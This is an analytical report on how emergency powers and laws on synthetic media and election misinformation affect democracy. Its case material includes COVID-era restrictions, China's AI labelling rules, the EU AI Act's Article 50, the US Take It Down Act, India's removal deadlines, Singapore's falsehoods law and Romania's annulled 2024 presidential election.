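Case histories can't show how often emergencies damage democracy, because the most damaging emergencies are the best known. The Israel Democracy Institute's study, for example, links emergencies to faster democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, but the researchers chose countries where democracy had already declined.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, including some that did not erode, and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They had summarized an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). In that version, they measured erosion with expert ratings from V-Dem, which show 54 cases of substantial decline, and accounted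 for factors such as economic development and inequality. They estimated the increase at 59%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on choices in the analysis.

If the risk of serious decline in an ordinary year were 2%, a 75% increase would raise it to only 3.5%, and most emergencies would still end without lasting harm.

The harder problem is selection. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies, in which case the two will occur together even if the emergency does nothing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 democracies have leaders like this. Their countries each have a 20% chance of decline, and the other 80 each have a 2% chance, whether or not they declare an emergency. If half of the 20 declare one but only a quarter of the 80 do, the expected rates of decline are

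with an emergency: (10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.02) / 30 = 8.0%

without an emergency: (10 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.02) / 70 ≈ 4.6%.

With these invented numbers, the first rate is 75% higher than the second, the same gap that Lührmann and Rooney found, even though emergencies in this example have no effect. Adjusting for wealth and inequality would not remove the problem, since neither measures what a leader intends. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, itself calls emergencies a potential "symptom" of a seriously ill democracy.

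Turkey's experience suggests that selection and real effects can occur together. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government had tightened its control of the media and the courts well before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed, it jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed independent news outlets. It also secured a new constitution that has let the president govern by decree since the emergency ended in 2018. Erdoğan might have sought all this without the emergency, but he probably could not have done it so quickly.

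### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, and no government chose the timing. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency over it. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) could therefore compare how governments responded to much the same threat. They scored constitutions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so.

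Governments that stood to gain more power were significantly more likely to declare an emergency, in democracies as well as autocracies. How easily they could declare one made no clear difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates also show that declarations became significantly more likely as recorded infections rose, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". Governments seem to have responded both to the disease and to the chance to gain power.

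Bjørnskov and Voigt collected 132 incidents of governments acting against the press, including arrests of journalists, new restrictive laws and crackdowns on "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to be responsible for these incidents than governments that had not. In autocracies, though, the constitution seemed to matter. Among those whose constitutions gave the executive large emergency powers, 52% arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions gave it few. But the difference may exist because more repressive states write constitutions that grant more emergency powers.

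The declaration may have mattered so little partly because many governments didn't need it. Among democracies whose leaders had weak powers to rule by decree in normal times, 79% declared an emergency. Where leaders had strong decree powers, between 41% and 60% did. Argentina's president declared no emergency over the pandemic but issued about 50 emergency decrees.

Edgell and colleagues scored 144 countries on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards between March and December 2020, whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Lockdowns counted only if they were discriminatory, abusive, disproportionate or indefinite. Restrictions on the media were the most common major violation, occurring in 90 countries. Emergency measures had no time limit in 51 countries, and 39 governments themselves spread seriously false information about the virus. The media figure probably overstates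 pandemic censorship, because researchers could not always separate new restrictions from old ones.

Countries with more violations did not report significantly fewer COVID-19 deaths. Countries that restricted the media did report fewer, but Edgell and colleagues suspect that censorship made it easier to hide deaths. If they are right, rules meant to protect the public from false information made death counts less reliable.

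Many of the violations did not last. Between the second quarters of 2020 and 2021, the number of countries with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 to 83, according to V-Dem figures in *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. Courts and parliaments in many democracies resisted or weakened emergency measures. This is evidence that emergency restrictions do not always become permanent, although a year is too short to tell whether the remaining ones did. A count of violations would also miss an offence that remains law but goes unused, like Hungary's.

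### Where the comparison with AI fails

When a war ends or an epidemic subsides, opponents of emergency powers have an occasion to demand that the government give them up. An emergency over synthetic misinformation would have no obvious end, because nobody expects the tools for making deepfakes to disappear. Higgs's pattern also applies less well here, because it requires a period after the emergency in which powers can recede.

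Governments have mostly avoided this difficulty by using ordinary statutes. These usually have no expiry date, so they stay in force without being extended. Lührmann and Rooney's 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of the likely effect of a deepfake law. Research that counts emergencies will also miss governments that can already restrict speech without declaring one.

A government that declares an emergency for other reasons can still use it to ban what it calls false information. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024, the military's first order banned political activity and "fake news" and placed all media under military control. Yoon mainly complained about the opposition in parliament, and within hours legislators voted to end martial law. Martial law might have lasted longer if there had been a more convincing danger, such as an attack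 shown in a fake video.

Courts usually have more room to review ordinary statutes. In February 2026 Malaysia's Federal Court upheld the words "offensive" and "annoy" in section 233, but called the charge against Quah "baseless" because the constitution protected her post, according to The Star's *Two words reinstated in Act* (2026). Her lawyer said prosecutors would now have to show intent to cause harm. Three months later, the Court of Appeal ruled that no court can review the king's decision on whether an emergency exists, The Vibes' *Court of Appeal* (2026) reports. Malaysians can therefore challenge a prosecution under the permanent speech law, but not the declaration of an emergency like the one that produced the 2021 ordinance.

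## Laws that label, remove or punish synthetic media

Most governments have used ordinary statutes against synthetic media. These laws require people to disclose that AI made something, let victims demand its removal, let officials order its removal, or set prison terms for whoever made or shared it. Many laws combine several of these measures.

### Disclosure

China has the most extensive labelling rules. Its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must add a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata that includes the service's name or code and a reference number. The audible label can be a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

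China's labelling rules require platforms to check the metadata of what people post and add a notice if it shows that a file is synthetic. If only the uploader says the file is synthetic, the notice warns that it may be. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected synthetic content. Sources disagree on whether platforms have to look for these traces. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a duty to detect and label. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates an article by Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, who writes that detection is not mandatory. The wording of the rules favours Yu's reading, since it covers what platforms do after they detect traces of AI and doesn't clearly require them to search.

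Yu, an official, justifies the rules by arguing that AI abuse has spread fraud and disinformation, eroded trust in online information and threatened social stability. This is close to the claim that disorder leads to control. But according to Yu, China first required labels on synthetic content in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its censorship system is much older. Labelling rules therefore began before fakes became widespread, as the government-led account predicts.

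The labels also make authors easier to trace. Users can ask for a file without a visible label, but the service must then keep logs for at least six months. Yu presents the system as a way to find out who generated something and where. Police could use it to find a fraudster or the maker of a satirical video of a mayor.

The Measures contain no penalties or appeal procedure. Regulators and police punish violations under other laws, and anyone contesting a penalty must use general administrative law, in courts that the Communist Party controls.

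Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign removed more than 5.61 million items and took action against over 49,000 accounts. It targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The state news agency gives no breakdown, so the figures don't show how much of the material was political. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, links to a story about action against 13,421 accounts over false content without an AI label.

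Some of the cases that police publicize are quite ordinary. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) covers 14 cases, including fake videos of car crashes. One man had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-made, so China punishes at least some of the false denials that produce a liar's dividend. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. But China's wider speech rules also cover criticism of officials. Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026) reports that police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings.

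The European Union's rules are narrower. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form, though companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. Organizations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor is responsible for it. Satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

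Article 50 gives nobody the power to decide whether a claim is true or to remove it. National regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which companies can challenge in court. The Commission says it aims to help people judge how far to trust what they see. The law firm William Fry notes that those who only pass on other people's AI content do not have to label it, whereas Chinese platforms have to check it.

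The Commission also says that private individuals don't have to label deepfakes they post for personal reasons. This protects ordinary users from regulators, but it also exempts some of the people most likely to deceive others. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that no single marking technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough to meet the law's requirements, so the EU's voluntary code recommends combining several. Companies have nevertheless begun to comply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models.

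### Whether labels work

Yu cites a Chinese survey in which 60% of respondents thought labels helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of the committee that issued guidance for the system ran the survey, and people can believe a label helps them when it doesn't. Two experiments from 2024 tested more directly whether labels help.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to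 1.96), although 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, but it would probably have detected a reduction in persuasion of more than about a fifth.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general.

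Labels may therefore make people slightly more suspicious of a text without changing what they conclude from it. The result on general concern is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that labels don't frighten people about information in general. But both experiments used ordinary policy arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in theirs. Neither tested a deceptive video, which is what lawmakers worry about most. The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes hurt their targets even among viewers who doubted the videos, so a label may not prevent such damage.

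A label also shows where something came from, not whether it is true. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 images online are synthetic and that 10 of those 100 are meant to deceive. If honest creators label their 90 images and deceivers label none, 910 unlabelled images remain. The rule raises the chance that an unlabelled image is a deceptive fake from 1.0% (10/1,000) to 1.1% (10/910). People who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity would be worse off. Having AI services mark the images they generate reduces this problem only if deceivers can't remove the mark or use a tool that doesn't add one.

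### Removal at a victim's request

The main US federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim or a representative signs the request and states in good faith that the subject did not consent. The platform decides whether the request is valid, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

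Victims had strong reasons to want the bill. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for it after a classmate made fake nude images of her that took months to get removed. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Public concern came before the law, as the public-led account predicts, but people were worried about sexual abuse and hardly at all about being unable to tell what was true.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, object that the law gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal. Platforms that remove lawful material in good faith also have legal protection, which makes removal the safe choice. If *p* is the chance that an image is unlawful, *L* the cost to the platform of leaving up an unlawful image, and *c* the cost of removing a lawful one, the platform saves money by removing whenever

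*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If *L* is 100 times *c*, a platform should remove anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. Someone could exploit this to hide an embarrassing news photograph by claiming it was an intimate image. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because he said nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, and the Act doesn't cover ordinary criticism, but his remark shows why critics worry about who will send removal requests.

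Two unfinished bills would extend protection beyond sexual images. One of them, the US NO FAKES bill, would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. In June 2026 EFF joined other signatories in asking the Senate Judiciary Committee to hold the bill back unless its text changed. Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress.

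In October 2026, Denmark introduced its own bill to protect faces and voices. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that it allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers others. Someone will have to decide when satire is dangerous misinformation, which is harder than deciding whether a person consented to a nude image.

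### What the Grok scandal showed

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to create sexualized images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after X promised stronger safeguards. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations but left the service available.

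Few political deepfakes have provoked anything as drastic as a national block on an AI tool. The EU also treats political deepfakes more leniently than sexual ones. A political deepfake only needs a label, but in June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifying" tools, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, was on a larger package that also postponed other obligations. In the United States, Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously but has passed no general law against political falsehood.

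In Western democracies, then, concerns about privacy and abuse seem to drive the strictest controls. This weakens the claim that AI-driven misinformation creates demand for authoritarian control, because a law against fake nude images doesn't depend on widespread confusion about what is true. Such an image can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The blocks themselves are weaker evidence. Indonesia and Malaysia already banned pornography and regularly blocked websites, so blocking Grok required no new power. Political speech can also lead to restrictions on AI. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked because they insulted President Erdoğan, and an insult doesn't have to be false.

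### Removal on an official's order

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways India's government can get posts removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block posts on specified grounds, such as national security and public order. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015, partly because of its procedural safeguards. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose this protection if it leaves unlawful content up after an official notice. This second route covers more kinds of content than section 69A and has weaker safeguards.

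Officials send many of the section 79 notices through Sahyog, a portal that a Home Ministry unit set up. Since 20 February 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*), platforms have had three hours to comply instead of 36. They have two hours to deal with complaints about intimate images, nudity or impersonation. The rules that set these deadlines also require prominent labels on synthetic content and, where possible, permanent metadata that helps trace it.

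Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports that officials considered 36 hours too long once a post had gone viral. The concern is reasonable because most of a post's audience may see it on the first day. But *India Tightens Deepfake Rules (IANS, 2026)* reports that the three-hour deadline applies to "unlawful information", which includes genuine video and ordinary text. The government presented the change as a measure against deepfakes, but it also gained faster removal of other unlawful content. This breadth favours the government-led account.

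Critics cited by Singh object that three hours leaves little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that also remove parody and political commentary. The formula above shows why, since a platform that can't investigate has to act on its first estimate of *p*, and the loss of legal protection makes *L* very large. Notices must now give reasons, but the user has little chance to challenge them before the platform removes the post.

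An Indian court struck down an earlier government plan for an official fact-check unit, but in September 2025 the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the Sahyog portal. X appealed. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that in August 2026 X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that X join the portal.

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister make the initial decision to act against a false statement of fact, if doing so is in the public interest. Ministers usually issue a correction direction, which requires the author to post a notice linking to the government's version of the facts but leaves the original online. A minister can also order the author to take the statement down, or order a platform to block it in Singapore. Recipients must comply by the stated deadline,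 even while an appeal is pending.

The government argues that corrections add information and let readers compare the two versions. That is an advantage over deletion, and the law does not cover opinions. But ministers can order corrections to statements about their own departments, and the first four recipients of these orders, in 2019, were opposition politicians, an opposition party and a critical website. Like China's labelling rules, the law predates generative AI, and none of these early cases involved a deepfake.

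A recipient must ask the minister to cancel the order before appealing to the High Court. The judge can set the order aside if the statement was true, was not a statement of fact, or did not come from the recipient, or if compliance is technically impossible. The recipient cannot appeal on the ground that the order did not serve the public interest. In 2021 Singapore's highest court upheld the law but set aside part of one direction against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party. Recipients can therefore get independent review, but the correction has usually been up for months before a challenge succeeds.

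In November 2025 Singapore also passed a law creating an online safety commission that can order platforms to remove abusive material after a victim complains. Sending complaints through the commission could stop some false requests, but it gives the state another power over content.

### Criminal penalties

Prison is the harshest penalty, but defendants who face it usually get the strongest procedural protection, at least where courts are independent. Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate deepfake carries up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and three if it depicts a child. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and, for images of adults, that the image did not concern a matter of public interest. The Act's removal procedure has no public-interest exception, so a person whose picture a platform has deleted may have nobody to hear the newsworthiness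 argument that a criminal defendant can make to a jury.

Singapore's law is broader. A person who knowingly spreads a false statement that is likely to harm public security, influence an election or reduce public confidence in the government can receive up to five years in prison. Using bots or fake accounts can double that. Accurate reporting on a scandal also reduces confidence in the government, so critics' main protection is the requirement that the speaker knew the statement was false.

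### The five questions applied

| Law | Who decides | Independent reversal | Scope | Reaches criticism of rulers | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling Measures | AI services and platforms, under regulators | None in practice | All AI-made content | Yes, together with other speech laws | None |
| India's 2026 rules | Officials and courts | High courts, usually after removal | Any unlawful content, plus labels | Yes | None |
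| EU Article 50 | AI companies and professional users, under national regulators | Courts | Machine-readable marks, deepfakes and some text | Requires a label only | None |
| Singapore's 2019 law | Any minister | High Court, on limited grounds | False statements of fact online | Yes | None |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms for removal, courts for crimes | No set appeal against removal | Intimate images | Only through misuse | None |

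China's system is authoritarian control as defined here, because the authorities can use it against critics and no independent court will stop them. Labelling is a small part of that system. In a country with independent courts, much the same labelling rules would burden companies and put anonymity at risk, but critics could go to court if the authorities used the rules against them.

India and Singapore are harder to classify. Courts in both countries sometimes rule against the government, but officials can remove or correct political speech before a court rules. Review that takes months is not very effective for a comment made during a protest or a campaign. India's three-hour deadline worsens this problem, while Singapore's preference for corrections reduces it.

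Article 50 and the Take It Down Act don't meet the definition. The Take It Down Act's removal procedure has weaker appeal rights than Singapore's, but it covers only a narrow kind of image and gives ministers no power to decide what is false. If Congress extended it to all misleading images of politicians, the lack of an appeal would matter far more.

### Scores for twelve democracies

Dairova (2025), in *Regulating Lies*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, scored 50 government responses to disinformation that 12 democracies issued between 2010 and 2024. Each response received up to 12 points for each of three risks to free expression: an unclear definition of disinformation, centralized authority to decide what counts, and strict penalties. The formula was

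risk = (definition + centralization + strictness) × legal status × activity status.

Legal status was weighted from 0.6 to 1.0, with proposals and voluntary measures counting less than laws in force. Activity status was weighted 1.0 for current measures and 0.8 for lapsed or COVID-specific ones. Half of the 50 responses had no penalties. The average country score was 9.09, with Finland lowest at 1.92 and Hungary highest at 18.34. Germany scored 10.97 and the United States 11.19.

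Dairova then grouped the countries by similarity. The averages below use the original scales, on which a higher number means a clearer definition but more centralization and stricter penalties.

| Countries | Clarity of definition (0–3) | Centralization (0–3) | Strictness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Netherlands, Portugal | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Australia, Britain, France, Latvia | 2.56 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
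| Germany, Slovakia, Spain, United States | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Hungary | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The two middle groups have similar centralization and strictness but very different definitions. Britain and France, for example, usually specify what must be false, what the speaker must intend and what harm must follow, while Germany and the United States do so less consistently. A government could therefore lower the risk considerably by writing a better definition, while keeping all its penalties.

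The scores are less useful for ranking countries. One person did all the coding, so the 97.2% agreement between rounds shows only that she was consistent. A country's score is an average, so a government can lower it by adding media literacy programmes while keeping a harsh law. The American score includes the Honest Ads Act, which Congress never passed, and predates the Take It Down Act. The formula also has no term for appeals, so a removal order scores the same whether or not a judge can cancel it.

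To validate the scores, Dairova compared them with a press freedom index and found that laws with higher risk scores tended to come from countries with less press freedom (ρ = −0.39, *p* = 0.0046). A sample of 50 independent observations would give that *p*-value, but the press freedom figures cover only 12 countries. With 12 observations, the same correlation would have a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the comparison is weak evidence that the scores measure what they should.

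Hungary's 2020 emergency speech offence has the highest score of any response in the thesis, but that score may be too low. The offence gets 8 points for its unclear definition and the maximum 12 each for centralization and strictness, for a total of 32 out of 36. The discount for lapsed and COVID-specific measures would reduce that to 25.6, but the discount is hard to justify because later emergencies made the offence usable again.

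## Extraordinary measures to protect elections

A late correction can't change votes that people have already cast, so if fear of synthetic media pushes democracies into drastic central action, it will probably do so first during elections. In the most drastic case so far, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, two days before the runoff.

### The intelligence notes and the ruling

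Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% about three weeks earlier. On 2 December the court confirmed the result after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified several intelligence notes about the campaign, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff, as International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) records.

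The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organizers on Telegram told supporters which hashtags and emojis to post, and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat copies as original. One TikTok user, Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

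The service also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, in its *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It thought their scale and methods pointed to a state-backed attacker, but it had no clear data on who was responsible or whether the attacks had affected the election.

Other details in the notes make the online campaign look less artificial. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos, but only 76 existed purely to promote Georgescu. It believed that the people behind the campaign were basically coordinated volunteers who did not use bot farms on the platform. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* reported no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. Views jumped into the hundreds of millions only after 25 November, when the first round was over and many people were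 presumably looking up the surprise winner.

The court's reasoning, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarizes, had four main steps:

1. The constitution requires the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, so it could act without a complaint.
2. Voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unlawful influence. Unlabelled campaign videos and the exploitation of TikTok's algorithms had violated it.
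3. The extra visibility that one candidate gained in this way put the others at an unfair disadvantage.
4. That candidate's declaration of zero spending contradicted the intelligence notes, which broke the rules on transparent campaign finance.

The court concluded that these violations had compromised the entire election. It ordered a new one and kept Iohannis in office beyond the end of his term.

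### How much of the case concerned AI

Very little of the evidence concerned AI. The court referred to the "non-transparent" use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", a phrase that has helped give the case its reputation as a warning about AI. But the two domestic intelligence notes and the Interior Ministry's note don't mention AI. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) says that Russia uses deepfakes to defame "inconvenient candidates" in Western elections, and that the Kremlin uses propaganda tailored to individuals by generative AI to try to influence Romanian society. But it doesn't name Georgescu or identify any AI-made item from the Romanian campaign.

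The same note contained most of the evidence against Russia. According to Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports*, it was the only one of five declassified reports to indicate a significant Russian role.

The court may have counted TikTok's recommendation system as AI, which would make its wording more accurate. But such systems rank human-made posts as well as synthetic ones. The campaign relied on human influencers, paid promotion and volunteers with instructions, all of which existed long before generative AI.

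It was also cheap. The Interior Ministry reported that one set of influencers received about 400 lei for every 20,000 followers. At that rate, a single post to all 8 million followers of the influencers it studied would have cost

(8,000,000 / 20,000) × 400 = 160,000 lei,

or roughly €32,000. This fits the argument of Simon and colleagues that the cost of producing content was never what limited manipulation.

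### Who paid for it

The Interior Ministry's note described about 130 TikTok accounts that used a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality". Influencers followed a script about the qualities of a good president without naming anybody, and comments under the videos then named Georgescu. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were helping. The ministry called this campaign "identical" to one that Russia had run in Ukraine.

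Less than three weeks after the notes became public, Euronews (2024) reported on an investigation by the Romanian outlet Snoop.ro which suggested that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for the campaign. The party's contractor, Kensington Communication, denies promoting Georgescu. In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the company says that someone altered its brief on the platform that recruited the influencers and changed its hashtag from "balance and sincerity". If so, someone hijacked a mainstream party's advertising, possibly Russia or Georgescu's supporters. Officials had likened the operation to Russian information warfare, but it seems to have begun with funding from a Romanian party.

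Prosecutors have also charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. VSquare reported in mid-2025 that nobody had yet proved Russian influence. That September, the prosecutor general said a large-scale Russian hybrid campaign had influenced the election, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). President Nicușor Dan called the findings "consistent evidence". The court could not have relied on them, because they came nine months after its ruling.

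The most striking number in the intelligence notes, 25,000 accounts, is more doubtful. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* covers a February 2026 report by the US House Judiciary Committee, which quotes TikTok as saying it had neither found nor seen any evidence of such a network. Dan replied, in European Interest's *In a harsh response to the US*, that the report gave only part of one company's response and could not replace a legal assessment. The committee was campaigning against European speech rules, and TikTok has an interest in denying that anyone manipulated its platform. In November 2024 TikTok had also told Romanian officials about a possible network of manipulative accounts and another affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik. Russia may well have interfered even if the number is wrong.

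### The defence and the criticism

Defenders of the annulment can cite the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, argued that campaign rules would lose their effect if judges could never annul an election over gross violations. It also thought that foreign interference could do as much damage as violations by candidates, and that requiring proof of a changed result would be too strict. A candidate who rises from under 1% to nearly 23% in three weeks, with heavy undeclared promotion, gives a court some reason to doubt the result. Waiting until after the runoff could have meant removing a president whom voters had just elected.

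The same report also sets standards that the Romanian decision struggles to meet, although the Commission did not examine the facts of the case:

- Annulment should be a last resort.
- A court's power to annul on its own initiative should be exceptional and clearly regulated.
- Candidates who lose by the decision should be able to submit evidence and arguments.
- The decision should state the precise violations and evidence, and should not rest solely on classified intelligence.

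Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations. The evidence came almost entirely from intelligence notes that the president had declassified two days earlier. *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round* (Ragone, 2026) is largely critical, and its objections include debatable evidence and poor reasoning. The court had also barred another candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, that October for anti-democratic conduct. Critics suspected the court of helping the Social Democrats, because majorities that party controlled had appointed five of the six judges behind the decision.

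No other court has decided whether the annulment was justified. Nobody could appeal it, as the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH points out in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's application in February 2025, mainly because the right he relied on covers only elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one.

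Campaign finance was the strongest ground for annulment, since Georgescu had declared zero spending, which was hard to reconcile with the payments. Misinformation was the weakest ground, and the Venice Commission found it "hard to see" how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, because opponents routinely call each other's claims false.

Ordinary enforcement had also failed. On 20 November, election officials ordered the removal of Georgescu's unlabelled campaign material. TikTok received the order the next morning and took nearly 30 hours to confirm that it had blocked the posts in Romania. Officials still found such material online on election day. Ragone argues that problems like this should be dealt with before people vote. Enforcing an existing labelling rule faster would have been far less drastic than cancelling the election.

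### The 2025 rerun

Romania voted again in May 2025. After the authorities barred Georgescu, George Simion stood for the far right in his place and lost to Dan. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) found a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts that spread pro-Russian messages on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. A doctored Euronews story about the vote also circulated after the runoff. Cancelling the first election did not stop the manipulation, but the rerun went ahead.

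Georgescu went on trial in September 2026 with 21 other defendants. According to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026), prosecutors say he discussed a plan to turn protests in Bucharest violent. The alleged discussion took place after the court annulled the election, so a conviction would not show that the court had enough evidence when it ruled.

The court said it wanted to restore citizens' trust. Two years later, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the annulment a black stain on its history (Novacovici and Hera, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, 2026). Elena Lasconi, the liberal who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, said at the time that the court was "trampling on democracy" (OSW, *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election*, 2024), and she still condemned the decision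 in 2026 (Dobran, *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*, 2026). Lasconi lost her chance at the presidency, so she is hardly neutral, but her criticism is evidence that Georgescu's supporters are not the only people who oppose the annulment. Statements by two public figures are not enough to judge whether the wider public's trust has recovered.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court organizes elections, writes the rules for them and judges disputes over them. On 20 October 2022, ten days before a presidential runoff, it passed Resolution 23.714, which banned false or seriously decontextualized claims that harm the integrity of an election. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour around election day. After that, they faced fines of at least 100,000 reais an hour. The court's president could extend an order to identical content elsewhere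 without a new case, and could suspend a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed.

Generative AI did not prompt these powers. ChatGPT came out the following month, and the main concern was false claims about Brazil's voting machines.

In February 2024 the court issued Resolution 23.732 to regulate AI in campaigns. The resolution bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown consented, and requires labels on other AI-made campaign material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or, if elected, the office. The resolution became part of the standing rules on election advertising, which the court revises before each election.

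Brazil's Supreme Court refused within days to suspend the 2022 resolution. That is a form of review, but three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, including Alexandre de Moraes, who was the electoral court's president at the time. The rules show that one institution can write a speech rule, enforce it and hear the first challenge to its use. How much lawful criticism judges remove during a campaign, including the one that ended in October 2026, can't be determined from the rules alone.

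### Taiwan's unused law

Taiwan, a main target of Chinese influence operations, added Article 51-3 to its election law in May 2023. A candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake can ask the police to examine it and, if they confirm that it is fake, demand its removal. Platforms then have two days to comply or face a fine.

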